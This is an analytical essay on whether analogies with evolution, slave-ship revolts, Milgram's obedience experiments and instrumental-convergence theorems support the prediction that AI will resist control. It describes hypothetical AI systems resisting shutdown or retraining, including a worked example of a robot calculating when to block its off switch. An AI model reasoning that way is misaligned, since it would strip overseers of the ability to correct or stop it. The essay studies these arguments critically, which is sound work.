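# Do analogies with evolution and human rebellion show that AI will resist control?

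## The prediction, and how an analogy can support it

Many people who study the risks of artificial intelligence predict that advanced AI systems will resist human control. Resisting control means acting to prevent or evade shutdown, correction, retraining or limits set by the people in charge. The prediction applies to goal-directed systems, which choose actions for their expected outcomes and change course when they meet obstacles. A chess program is goal-directed in a narrow way. It guards its queen because losing the queen makes losing the game more likely, and it tries another line of attack when its opponent blocks one. An AI agent that spends a week on a software project is goal-directed more broadly, and its obstacles can include a person who wants to stop it.

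The AI systems that worry people most would be far more capable than any that exist, so nobody can observe them. Writers on both sides therefore reason from cases they know better, mostly human beings and biological evolution. Philosophers call the familiar case in an analogy the source and the case under discussion, here AI, the target.

### Weak and strong forms of the prediction

The weak form of the prediction is that some goal-directed AI systems will resist control in some conditions. The strong form is that almost all sufficiently capable ones will do so by default, meaning unless their makers find and apply a special way to prevent it.

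Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes roughly the same distinction in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), though his subject is power-seeking, which is broader than resistance to control. He rejects the claim that training will inevitably produce systems that seek power, because he thinks it treats a loose argument about incentives as a proof. He does accept what he calls a "more moderate and more robust version", in which AI models develop many strange behaviours for many reasons, some fraction of those behaviours will be coherent and persistent, and some fraction will be destructive. This version doesn't require anyone to predict which story will come true.

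Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are at the other end. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that an AI smarter than all of humanity, built with anything like present methods, would kill everyone. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews the book and finds its thesis unproven. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) falls in between. Carlsmith writes that advanced agents with problematic objectives "might have default incentives to disempower humans", which combines the "default" of the strong form with the "might" of the weak one.

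One clear case of a system evading a shutdown would establish the weak form of the prediction. The strong form covers nearly all designs, goals and training methods, including ones nobody has tried, so no single case could establish it.

### Three comparisons

The most familiar comparison is with human rebellion. People resist captivity and coercion, often when they suffer greatly for it and face stronger opponents, and their intelligence helps them do it. The argument is that if AI systems come to plan as well as people do, they will resist constraint as people do. A related argument, about domination, is that humans have domesticated or exterminated less intelligent animals, so a more intelligent AI would do the same to humans. In *We’re told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018), Steven Pinker presents this second argument in order to reject it. A creature could easily be prone to dominating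 the weak without being prone to rebelling against whoever constrains it, or the reverse.

Another comparison is with how humans came to have their goals. Natural selection favoured ancestors with high inclusive genetic fitness, an organism's success in passing on its genes, including through its effect on relatives' reproduction. Yet few people aim at that. They want food, sex, company and amusement, and many use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example, retold by Kraus, of craving ice cream and Doritos. Similarly, a developer might train a system to be helpful and end up with one that pursues something else, a failure known as inner misalignment. The comparison supports the prediction that AI will resist control only with a further premise, usually instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will have the same intermediate aims, such as staying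 in operation.

The remaining comparison is with evolution as a process that may start again among machines. If AI systems that avoid being switched off leave more copies or successors, such systems will become common, whatever any one designer intended. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) is the best-known statement of this view. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), a recent formal treatment, does not require the systems to reason about their own survival. This comparison is only partly an analogy, because its proponents think AI development could become an actual case of natural selection, while the other two comparisons rest on a likeness between different things.

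### How training and natural selection work

A modern AI model is a neural network, which is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, combined by fixed arithmetic. A language model takes in text as numbers and outputs probabilities for the next word. Kraus explains that engineers arrange billions of these weights and then refine them over months by running fairly simple algorithms on trillions of words. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line or can work it out by looking at 500 billion numbers.

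The refining method is gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the network's measured error. Suppose the training text contains "the cat sat on the mat", and the network, given the first five words, assigns "mat" a probability of 0.20. A standard measure of the error is the negative logarithm of that probability, here 1.61. For each weight the algorithm calculates how the error would change if that weight rose very slightly, and then moves the weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the error:

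new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in weight)

After one such step, the probability of "mat" might be 0.21 and the error 1.56. Training repeats this step an enormous number of times. Later, developers usually use reinforcement learning, in which they give the model tasks, score its attempts, and adjust the weights to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable.

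Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs because heritable variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) describes how this works over one generation of an animal species. The animals are born, collectively take billions of learning steps during their lives, and die, and what they learned is lost. Some left more offspring than others, so the balance of traits shifts slightly. In the simplest model, with asexual organisms, a variant that leaves 1% more offspring than its rivals and starts as 1% of the population needs about 460 generations to become half of it.

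Natural selection and gradient descent both accumulate small changes according to a score, and neither requires anyone to understand the result. The comparison with human goals rests on this similarity. But gradient descent calculates how to adjust every weight to improve the score, and it does this in the same network that developers will use. In natural selection, mutations arise regardless of their usefulness, and the only feedback is the number of descendants. Selection also acts on genes, which must then build a brain that does its own learning.

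### What makes an analogy a good argument

In an argument by analogy, we infer that because a source resembles a target in certain known respects and has some further feature, the target plausibly has that feature too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) follows John Maynard Keynes in calling the known similarities the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy.

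We can't judge an analogy by counting similarities and differences, because a similarity can be real but irrelevant to the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", among swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so.

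According to the philosopher Mary Hesse, an analogy can support a prediction only if the known similarities are causally connected, in the source, to the predicted feature. There must also be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of causes operate in the target, and the target must not turn out to lack any essential property of the source. For example, physicists once modelled heat as a fluid with great success, but they later found that heat is not conserved. Because conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow, the analogy became unacceptable on Hesse's account.

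Paul Bartha later put the standard more flexibly, as two conditions. The first, prior association, requires a clear connection in the source between the known likenesses and the projected feature. The second, potential for generalization, requires some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, and no critical difference that would prevent it. The connection need not be causal; it can be a mathematical proof, for example. Which differences are critical depends on the connection.

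Under these conditions, the analogy with human rebellion depends on why humans resist constraint and whether the same cause exists in an AI system. If people resist because confinement would wreck their plans, then any good planner shares the cause. If they resist out of fear, resentment or a desire for status that natural selection built into primates, an AI system may well lack that cause. Other similarities, such as using language or being able to work out that someone is watching, don't support the analogy until someone shows how they are connected to the resistance.

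Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same test when it suits their case. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their book, they imagine someone who knows biological arms well but has never seen a robot arm. Such a person might expect the robot arm to have soft skin and something like blood. Human arms have those features mostly because evolution could build them easily, and a metal arm with a motor works without them. Yudkowsky and Soares use this example to explain why AI systems need not share human values. A sceptic can use the same argument to say that AI systems need not share the human drive to stay alive and free.

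### Four things people use analogies for

Much of the disagreement over these comparisons comes from people using them for different purposes. Some analogies only illustrate an idea. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares compare engineers, who can produce a network's weights without understanding them, to parents, who can make a baby without knowing how its DNA will shape its behaviour. The comparison conveys the idea quickly but adds no evidence for it.

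An analogy can also prove that something is possible, and one source case is enough for that. *IABIED Book Review* describes an argument of this kind, in which the existence of humans is the "existence proof" that general intelligence can transform the world. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts a similar use of human evolution, to show that a process that selects for some criterion can produce a thing with goals other than fulfilling that criterion, but objects that people want to conclude much more. A proof of possibility supports the weak form of the prediction but does little to support the strong form.

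Some people get a probability by treating the source of the analogy as a sample and taking a base rate from it. If most intelligent agents held under constraint have resisted, perhaps most AI systems will. This requires a fair count of the whole class, including dogs, soldiers and office workers as well as rebels. For the comparison with human goals, the sample is tiny. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the pessimist calls human evolution "our only example" of an outer process of optimization producing a general intelligence. The optimist replies that she was hoping for evidence about AI. Base rates also stop being a good guide once direct evidence is available. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* gives the example of war casualties. Most wars kill or injure fewer than a million people, which is a reasonable starting point for guessing the toll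 of the next war but a ridiculous basis for estimating the toll of a war already under way, about which there are reports.

The most ambitious use of an analogy is as evidence of a mechanism. The source shows a cause at work, and the argument is that the same cause will operate in the target. Only this use could give the strong form much support, because a cause common to all capable goal-directed systems would explain why almost all of them should resist. Hesse's and Bartha's conditions are also most demanding for this use.

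An analogy that fails those conditions can still be useful. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. Metal points attract that fluid, and in 1749 he guessed that they would attract lightning too, though he knew of no cause linking the shared properties to the attraction. "Let the experiment be made," he wrote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry separates arguments that give a conclusion some degree of probability from arguments that show it deserves investigation. Franklin's argument is of the second kind, and the comparisons used for AI also show at least that their conclusion deserves investigation.

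### Intelligence and evolved origin

The mechanism is particularly hard to identify because, until recently, every intelligent agent anyone had observed was also a product of natural selection. Two explanations of human resistance therefore fit the evidence equally well. The first is that using intelligence to pursue goals causes resistance, wherever the intelligence came from. The second is that natural selection causes it by producing creatures that fight to survive, and intelligence only makes them better at fighting. Statisticians call two possible causes that always occur together confounded.

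Pinker relies on the second explanation. He writes that human intelligence "just so happens" to be a product of natural selection, an inherently competitive process, so in humans reasoning comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argue that AI systems never went through natural selection and so had no need to evolve a survival instinct. They conclude that intelligence and survival are "decoupled" in AI.

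The confound weakens this conclusion as much as the one it opposes. Someone who has only seen the two causes together cannot tell that the evolved origin was responsible. Pinker's best-known illustration is that jet planes outfly eagles but do not swoop down to seize cattle. This does not separate the causes either, because a jet plane pursues no goals and nobody expected it to resist anything. Zador and LeCun do look for variation among animals. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight for dominance. That is decent evidence against a simple link between intelligence and dominance. It is weaker evidence against a link between intelligence and resistance to control, because an animal with no interest in ruling its herd may still fight hard against capture.

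Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows exactly how far the human case can go. For two rival hypotheses it says:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. The figures below are invented. They include a third possibility, that human resistance comes from something peculiar to human societies rather than from either of the other two causes. To keep the calculation simple, we assume that exactly one of the three is true.

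| Cause of resistance | Probability before | Chance that humans resist, if true | Probability after | Chance that a capable AI resists, if true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.435 | 0.9 |
| Evolved origin | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.435 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.1 |

Before taking the human case into account, the chance that a capable AI resists is 0.30 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.1 + 0.40 × 0.1, or 34%. Afterwards it is 45%, so human rebellion does support the prediction. But the whole increase comes from "neither" becoming less likely. The likelihood ratio between intelligence and evolved origin is 0.9 divided by 0.9, which is 1, so the odds between them don't change.

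Everyone already knew that humans rebel, so strictly speaking a Bayesian cannot update on it. The usual solution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry traces to Wesley Salmon and others, is to let analogies help set the starting probabilities. The arithmetic then shows what a consistent person should build into those probabilities.

### Why more examples add so little

Textbooks on reasoning advise that a conclusion is stronger when several analogies support it. Suppose we add a second evolved and intelligent species that resists captivity, with the same likelihoods as before. The chance that a capable AI resists rises from 45% to 49%. With more species it approaches 50% but never passes it, because the extra species make "neither" very unlikely while leaving intelligence and evolved origin equally likely. Someone who treated each species as independent evidence, as strong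 as the first, would reach 98% after ten species.

The ceiling depends entirely on the starting odds between those two explanations. If a person starts out thinking evolved origin is three times as likely as intelligence to be the explanation, their estimate will level off at 30%. If they start with the reverse odds, it will level off at 70%. Two people with these different starting odds could study all the same evidence from natural history and still disagree, and this is more or less what has happened.

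In practice the likelihood ratio is near 1 but not exactly 1, because animals vary in intelligence and a careful study of that variation might slightly favour one explanation. Very simple organisms also avoid harm, which suggests that selection can produce self-protection without much intelligence. But intelligence might also be enough to produce it without selection.

The comparison with human goals has a similar problem. Humans are the only example of a general intelligence whose goals diverged from what an outer process selected for, and that process was natural selection. The divergence might be typical of optimization in general, or it might owe a good deal to the sparse feedback that natural selection gives. Citing human rebellion and human contraception as separate lines of evidence counts the same species and history twice. The argument from competition among AI systems is less vulnerable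 to this problem, because if an evolved origin causes resistance, AI systems that underwent natural selection would be expected to acquire it. That argument depends instead on whether such selection will happen.

Separating the two explanations requires cases where intelligence or evolved origin is present without the other. Such cases have begun to appear. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that intelligence and goal-directed behaviour seemed inseparable in animals until language models conversed intelligently with little sign of goals. Companies are now deliberately adding goals because autonomous agents are useful and profitable. With the invented figures above, a single goal-directed AI system that resisted shutdown would give a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of intelligence, more than any number of animals could supply, and one that allowed shutdown would give the same ratio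 against it. The ratio for resistance would be too high if the system had learned to resist from the writings of evolved humans, which make up much of its training data.

Human history can't be used to separate the effects of intelligence from those of evolved origin, because everyone in it had both. Some people rebelled while many more obeyed, and neither trait can explain that difference.

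## What human rebellion and obedience show

People with very different aims resist being locked up, forced to work or manipulated. A missionary and a gambler may share no aims, yet both will try to escape from prison. The natural explanation is that resistance comes from having aims at all, rather than from any particular aim, because confinement gets in the way of almost anything a person might want. If that is right, an AI system with aims would resist too, even though it never had a body, a childhood or a tribe to defend.

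The missionary and the gambler also share an evolved human nature, so their case doesn't show whether aims alone are enough to produce resistance. Evidence from humans can still show how consistently people resist control and what prompts them to, which affects how much resistance we should expect from AI.

### Rebellion and domination

The fear that machines will come to dominate humans is older than computers. In an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*, Samuel Butler wrote that humans were creating their own successors. He expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and probably to be better off, since the machines would need someone to feed and repair them. Butler's machines have no ambition or jealousy, and none of them refuses an order. They gain supremacy because more people every day spend their lives tending them.

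Even in Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1920), the play that introduced the word "robot", the robots revolt only after some of them are made more like people. A factory makes them as artificial workers with no wants of their own, and they are mostly docile until one of its scientists alters some of them. The altered robots then lead the others in killing almost all of humanity.

The best-known modern version is the "gorilla problem" of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The ancestors of gorillas gave rise to a more intelligent species, ours, and gorillas now survive only if humans let them. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell argues without the gorilla comparison that intelligence gives humans power over other species, that humans are going to build systems more intelligent than themselves, and that they will then have to keep power over those systems forever. He still uses the comparison,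 for example in The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025). Other writers compare humanity's prospects with those of Indigenous peoples in the Americas after Europeans arrived with better weapons and ships.

Gorillas never controlled humans, and the Aztecs never controlled the Spaniards, so neither comparison involves a rebellion. Both concern what a stronger party can do to a weaker one, and they give no direct evidence about whether an AI system would evade an instruction to shut down. Many human rebels did not want to rule anyone. Eugene Genovese, in *From Rebellion to Revolution* (1979), describes the guerrilla wars of the maroons, groups of runaway slaves, as attempts to withdraw from slave society.

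Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, complains that the gorilla comparison gives listeners a picture of helplessness without identifying what a machine could do, or how its abilities would give it power over people who oppose it. The complaint is fair, but critics tend to miss that the comparison shows how a stronger party can do great harm to a weaker one without wanting power over it. People endanger gorillas mainly by hunting them, clearing their forests and infecting them with diseases, and hardly anyone who does these things wants to dominate gorillas. But the comparison isn't evidence about resistance to control, which has to come from people whom somebody was trying to control.

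### How often captives revolted

Historians have counted resistance in the Atlantic slave trade unusually carefully, because shipping records include voyages without revolts. They can therefore estimate how often revolts happened rather than just list the famous ones, although the estimates differ widely.

According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Resisting Slavery*, the economic historian David Richardson found 392 shipboard revolts between about 1650 and 1860 in records of more than 27,000 slave voyages. He also found 93 attacks from the shore by Africans who were apparently free. The revolts alone give a rate of about 1.5%, but the records have gaps, and Richardson thinks that as many as 10% of ships in the eighteenth century may have had an insurrection. *The Costs of Coercion* (Behrendt, Eltis and Richardson, 2001) reports a revolt or attack on about 8.6% of ships returning to the French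 port of Nantes. PsyPost gives 2% of voyages as the most reliable estimate.

Estimates of how often captives rebelled on Dutch slave ships vary with the records used. In *A dreadful routine*, Meijboom (2023) searched 1,251 Dutch entries in the main database of slave voyages. He found 53 (about 4%) with a revolt, a foiled plot, or at least three captives who escaped or jumped overboard. The historian Johannes Postma had found uprisings on 11 of 58 voyages (19%) by a single Dutch company. That company's archive survives complete, so better records probably explain part of the gap. The captains may explain another part, since Meijboom traces many of the company's revolts to four men who had sailed together and trained one another.

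On any of these estimates, most ships crossed the Atlantic without a recorded revolt. This doesn't show that most captives accepted their situation, because crews shackled them, kept the weapons, and tortured and killed conspirators. Captives died in nearly every revolt, and almost all revolts ended with the captives dead or recaptured. Even when captives got a ship back to Africa, slavers there often seized it and sold them again.

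*Why didn't slaves revolt more often during the Middle Passage?* (Marcum and Skarbek, 2014) points to a further obstacle, the collective action problem. Every captive gains if a revolt succeeds, including those who took no part, but those who fight bear most of the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 300 captives values freedom at 100 and counts joining a revolt as a loss of 10. If they all fight, they have a 30% chance of winning, which is worth 30 to each of them, so they would all do better by fighting. But one extra fighter might raise the chance of winning by only 0.2 percentage points, which is worth 0.2 to that person, much less than the loss of 10. In a group of five, one extra fighter might add 12 points, which is worth more than the loss. The economist Leeson calls this the participation problem, and he also notes that small groups can escape it.

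This theory predicts, counterintuitively, that revolts should be more common on ships with fewer captives. Marcum and Skarbek found this pattern in data on voyages between 1750 and 1775. They conclude that captives also revolted more readily when they had more in common. PsyPost reports that captains knew this and deliberately bought people from different regions. Two groups that want freedom equally can therefore behave differently, depending on their size and whether their members can talk to each other.

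Revolts were also more likely on ships with fewer captive men. According to Behrendt and colleagues, slavers thought women were docile and restrained them less. They also often kept women near the store of arms, which allowed the women to supply weapons for a revolt. In *Into the Depths*, Jones (2022) describes how the historian Rebecca Hall found the same pattern in captains' logs and databases, with women often leading the revolts.

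The frequency of revolts depended heavily on where the captives came from. Upper Guinea supplied about 10% of the captives but accounted for 40% of the revolts, while Angola and the Congo basin supplied nearly half of the captives and accounted for 10% of the revolts. Revolts per captive were therefore roughly twenty times as high for Upper Guinea as for Angola and the Congo basin. Richardson, in *Shipboard Revolts, African Authority, and the Transatlantic Slave Trade* (2004), argues that failures of management on board can't explain such gaps, and he looks for the cause in the politics and economics of the supplying regions. In Senegambia, for example, political order was breaking down, and people there may have begun selling domestic slaves whom custom had protected. Marcum and Skarbek think regional causes matter less than the ability to organize. Nobody in this debate explains the differences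 by the captives' intelligence or by whether they had aims.

The 2% and 10% figures are poor base rates for AI systems because they measure open revolt under chains, armed guards and the threat of torture. Even under those conditions, the revolts had large effects. Traders doubled their crews to prevent them, and Richardson estimates that the added cost kept perhaps 600,000 people from being shipped in the long eighteenth century. Some of the obstacles would also be weaker for machines. Copies of a single AI model would have more in common than the captives on any ship, and a copy that is indifferent to its own deletion would not be deterred by the prospect of being deleted after a failed attempt. These considerations concern how easily an AI system could resist, but they don't show that it would have a reason to.

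### What the record leaves out

The best-known cases of human resistance are a badly biased sample, because revolts such as Spartacus's and the Haitian Revolution became famous while millions of days of forced obedience were forgotten. Anyone who estimates from memory how often people rebel will therefore guess too high.

Other biases work in the opposite direction, toward undercounting revolts. Slavers wrote the ships' logs, and Meijboom notes that captains and officers probably wanted to protect their reputations. A count of ships that returned to port also misses any ship that its captives destroyed or kept. Genovese and others have refuted earlier historians who took the scarcity of recorded revolts as a sign that enslaved people were docile.

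People also resist in ways they take care to hide. The political scientist James Scott studied this in *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), based on his fieldwork in a Malaysian rice-growing village in the late 1970s. Combine harvesters had recently taken away much of the paid work that the poorer villagers relied on. Scott recorded gossip against the rich, petty theft of rice, slow work, and a quiet attempt by groups of women to avoid planting for farmers who had hired the machines, but no uprising. The poor stayed polite to their employers' faces. Scott argues that open revolt is usually suicidal, so people without power choose forms of resistance that they can deny.

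Because people can hide their resistance, outward obedience is weaker evidence of inner acceptance, and the same is true for any agent that can tell when someone is watching. But if rebellion counts as resistance and obedience counts as hidden resistance, no behaviour could count against the claim that people always resist. Scott avoided this problem by living in the village and observing the theft and slow work directly. Anyone who suspects hidden resistance in a machine needs independent evidence of the same kind.

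### Experiments on freedom and authority

Laboratory experiments can vary the pressure on people while holding other things fairly constant. In 1966, the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people become motivated to restore a freedom they believe they have when someone threatens or removes it, a motivation he called reactance. In one experiment, Brehm and his colleagues asked students to rate several records and promised they could choose one to keep. The students later learned that the record they had ranked third was unavailable. Those who had expected a free choice tended to rate it more highly than before.

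In Brehm's theory, reactance depends on an expectation of freedom, so it isn't good evidence that constraint as such provokes resistance. People who never thought they had a freedom don't react to its absence, and the reaction is stronger when the freedom matters more to them. Similarly, Genovese lists the sudden withdrawal of privileges, together with hunger and extreme severity, among the immediate causes of many slave revolts. Richardson's suggestion about Senegambia, where people may have lost a customary protection against sale, would also fit. Nobody has established that AI systems have anything like reactance, but if they did, a system that had expected correction from the start would have less to react against than one that had operated freely for a year.

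Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale, first published in 1963, are the classic evidence for human obedience. Milgram told 40 men that they were helping with a study of memory. Each had to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and rising in 15-volt steps to 450. The other man was an actor and the shocks were fake. At 300 volts the actor pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards he stopped answering. Whenever a participant hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on. Twenty-six of the 40 men (65%) continued to 450 volts.

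Milgram then varied the experiment. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of participants obeyed fully. When two other "teachers", who were also actors, refused to continue, 4 of 40 did. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry calculated in 2014 that about 44% of participants obeyed fully across all the variations.

Later replications stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons. Jerry Burger found in 2009 that 70% of his American participants were willing to go past that point, compared with 82.5% in a similar version by Milgram. In Poland, Dariusz Doliński and colleagues reported in 2017 that 72 of 80 participants pressed every button up to that level. In Burger's recordings, the experimenter's strongest prompt was that the participant had no other choice. Nobody who heard it continued, which fits Brehm's theory well.

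The main doubt about Milgram's results is whether the participants believed the shocks were real. Gina Perry and colleagues found in his archived questionnaires that those who believed this were more likely to stop. Even allowing for this, many people kept doing something that distressed them because an experimenter asked them to.

Milgram's participants were intelligent, had aims of their own and could have walked out at any time, yet many obeyed. This is evidence against the idea that any creature with aims will throw off outside direction whenever it can. It is weaker evidence about captivity, because the experimenter took only an hour of their time and asked them to hurt somebody else, without threatening their own lives or plans. A person who obeyed him fully might still fight hard against being imprisoned.

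For the analogy, how much obedience varied matters more than the famous 65% figure. Among people from much the same population, obedience went from 10% to 65% when Milgram changed who else was in the room and how they behaved. The slave ships show a comparable spread. Having aims may well be necessary for resistance, but in humans it plainly isn't sufficient. Anyone who predicts that AI systems will resist by default therefore needs to explain why the systems' circumstances would bring out resistance.

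### Whether the drive to resist had to evolve

Zador, LeCun and Pinker all trace the human urge to dominate to evolution rather than intelligence. In Scientific American, Zador and LeCun compare intelligence to horns, which can help an animal dominate others but don't make it want to. They cite elephants and also orangutans, whose females don't seek dominance while competing males sometimes fight. They suspect that testosterone explains more of this pattern than intelligence does, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest. Pinker, quoted in a Human Progress essay, jokes that women are a highly advanced form of intelligence that evolved without the urge to become "ruthless conquistadors".

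This is a strong answer to the conquest comparison. If men and women are equally intelligent but differ in their appetite for conquest, then intelligence can't be what produces that appetite. But the argument doesn't weaken the prediction that AI will resist control, because women resist control too. The Human Progress essay concedes in a footnote that women have a strong instinct for self-preservation and won't let anyone interfere with their goals. The women who took part in shipboard revolts confirm this. Expecting AI to accept control because it lacks an appetite for conquest would be similar to the slavers' mistake of assuming that people who seemed less aggressive would also be less likely to rebel.

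The objection therefore has to be that evolution also produced the urge to resist, separately from the urge to rule. Human Progress offers such an account. Organisms had to stay alive to reproduce, so evolution made survival a central goal of nearly all of them. Evolution also made people resist manipulation by others who would override their goals for selfish ends. On this view, humans bring these tendencies to every situation, and an AI system would have them only if it had a similar history. This is plausible, but variation among people supports it much less than it supports the claim about dominance. The wish to live and to keep one's own goals is nearly universal in humans, which is equally consistent with the wish coming from evolution and with it coming from having goals.

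Some human resistance doesn't serve survival. Hunger strikers risk death to defy the people who hold them. Meijboom counts captives who jumped overboard as resisters, although other historians exclude them. A sceptic can answer that pride and hatred of subjection also evolved, and no human case can refute that. But these examples show that even in people, resisting control is separable from wanting to survive.

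Defenders of the prediction can then drop human drives from their argument. An agent with no wish to live might still resist being switched off, because it couldn't finish its task afterward. Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that a capable machine with a fixed objective will defend itself against interference that threatens the objective. This reply doesn't depend on fear, resentment or human history, so someone who relies on it can't count rebellions as evidence for it, except as cases in which planning and resistance happened to occur together.

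### Who forms the aims

Rebels had families, homes and plans before anyone enslaved them, and captivity interfered with all of these interests. An AI system has no earlier life for its makers to interrupt. Russell contrasts a robot with an ordinary employee, whom an employer must pay or persuade because the employee wants other things. A robot, he writes, has "no interests of its own". This is a serious difference by Bartha's standard, because the clash between existing interests and new constraints is a large part of why captivity leads people to resist.

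People born into slavery complicate the contrast. They had never been free, and their owners controlled their upbringing, yet many of them rebelled. Slaveholders used sermons, rewards and punishments to make them accept their place, but enslaved people had human needs and attachments that no owner had instilled. An AI developer doesn't have to overcome such needs and attachments, at least at the start of training, when a network's weights are close to random.

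Starting with a system that has no aims gives developers less of an advantage than it seems to. In *If We Succeed*, Russell worries about harm from objectives that people specify badly, which wouldn't require a machine to invent its own. Training can also leave a system with aims that nobody specified, and in an interview with CNN (2023) Russell suggested that systems trained to imitate human text will probably end up with human-like goals. If so, the system will already have those aims when somebody tries to correct them, and the fact that it once had none won't affect the conflict. A developer can adjust every weight in a network and still not know its aims, whereas a slaveholder knew roughly what the people he held wanted because he wanted most of the same things.

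## The argument from goals alone

Russell claims that a machine with a fixed objective will defend itself. He makes the point in a well-known line, quoted by Human Progress, about a robot that has to fetch coffee: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." The same is true of nearly any other errand, so the argument is meant to work without appealing to humans, animals or evolution. If it does work, it gives a reason to think that pursuing goals intelligently is enough to produce resistance, something the evidence from rebellions could not provide.

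Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems will have "basic drives" unless their designers counteract them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) kept the idea but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He points out that most people file their tax returns, but nobody supposes they have a drive to do it. They file because trouble with the tax office would interfere with things they want. Bostrom thinks an AI system could likewise protect its own existence because ceasing to exist would interfere with its goals.

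Bostrom also argues that such a system might be nothing like a person. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine's only goal might be to count the grains of sand on a particular beach. The argument is meant to apply even to that machine.

### What the argument assumes

Four things have to be true of the agent. Its goal must extend into the future, so that events after shutdown matter to it. It must know that someone may switch it off, and it must have some way of preventing this. It must also gain more than it loses by preventing shutdown.

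An example with invented numbers shows how these factors combine. Suppose the robot values the coffee's arrival at 100 and has a 90% chance of delivering it if left alone. If the robot is switched off, there is a 20% chance that a person will get the coffee instead, so accepting shutdown is worth 20. If the robot tries to block the switch and succeeds, it keeps its 90% chance of delivering the coffee. If it fails, the annoyed owner gives up on coffee. With a 50% chance of success, trying to block the switch is worth 0.5 × 90, or 45, so the robot resists. With a 20% chance, trying is worth only 18, so the robot accepts shutdown.

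The example shows why people who believe this argument are not much reassured when weak systems obey. The robot with poor chances obeys because of the same calculation that leads the other robot to resist, and it would stop obeying once its chances passed about 22%.

The result also depends on what happens after the shutdown. If an identical robot were ready to take over the errand, this one would gain nothing by resisting. Bostrom notes that software can easily copy itself, so an AI system may have little reason to protect any particular copy. It would have much more reason to protect its goal, because a copy retrained to fetch tea would not fetch the coffee. He therefore considers preserving goals more fundamental than survival for such systems, which suggests that they might accept shutdown but still resist retraining.

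*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper by three philosophers, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to protect its goals. Bostrom himself lists cases where an agent might change its goals, for example to win the trust of possible partners who can see what those goals are.

### Counting the possible goals

The coffee robot is a single case, with numbers chosen to make the point. To support the strong form of the prediction, the argument has to cover most goals a capable system might have, and one approach is to count them.

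Suppose an agent can either be off, which is one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. We know nothing about its goal, so we draw the value of each of the four outcomes at random from the same distribution. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest value, so the agent does better by staying on three times in four. With 99 other outcomes to choose from, it would do better by staying on 99 times in 100.

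The advantage of staying on comes from being able to choose later. If chance, rather than the agent, picked among the three outcomes, staying on would be worth only their average. For values drawn evenly between 0 and 1, being off would then be better than staying on half the time. The advantage also depends on the agent looking ahead. Suppose the agent must pass through a waiting room, with a random value of its own, before it reaches the three outcomes. An agent that cares only about the next moment compares being off with being in the waiting room, and being off is again better half the time.

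Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a much more general result. They worked with Markov decision processes, simplified worlds where an agent moves between states and collects a reward that depends on the state. Their proof starts from any goal and considers every way of reassigning the same values to different outcomes, so it doesn't require goals to be drawn at random.

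In the small example, suppose a goal gives 5 to being off and 3, 2 and 1 to the other outcomes. An agent with that goal would switch itself off. But there are 24 ways to assign those four numbers, and being off receives the 5 in only six of them. Whenever an assignment makes being off the best outcome, swapping its value with that of another outcome produces an assignment that favours staying on. Shutdown can therefore never be the best outcome in a majority of assignments. In the theorem, "most" goals means most of these reassignments, whichever goal one starts from.

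Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as roughly how well the agent could do from there, averaged over possible goals. If each outcome's value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose freely among three lasting outcomes has a power of 3/4, the expected value of the highest of three draws. By this definition, an agent that avoids shutdown is seeking power, even if it has no wish to rule anyone.

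They use the video game Pac-Man as an example, keeping the maze and the ghosts but letting the scoring rule be anything. When a ghost catches the player, the game ends and the screen never changes again, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of different situations. So under most scoring rules, a player who maximizes average reward over an unlimited future will avoid the ghosts, even though most of those rules are nothing like the real one.

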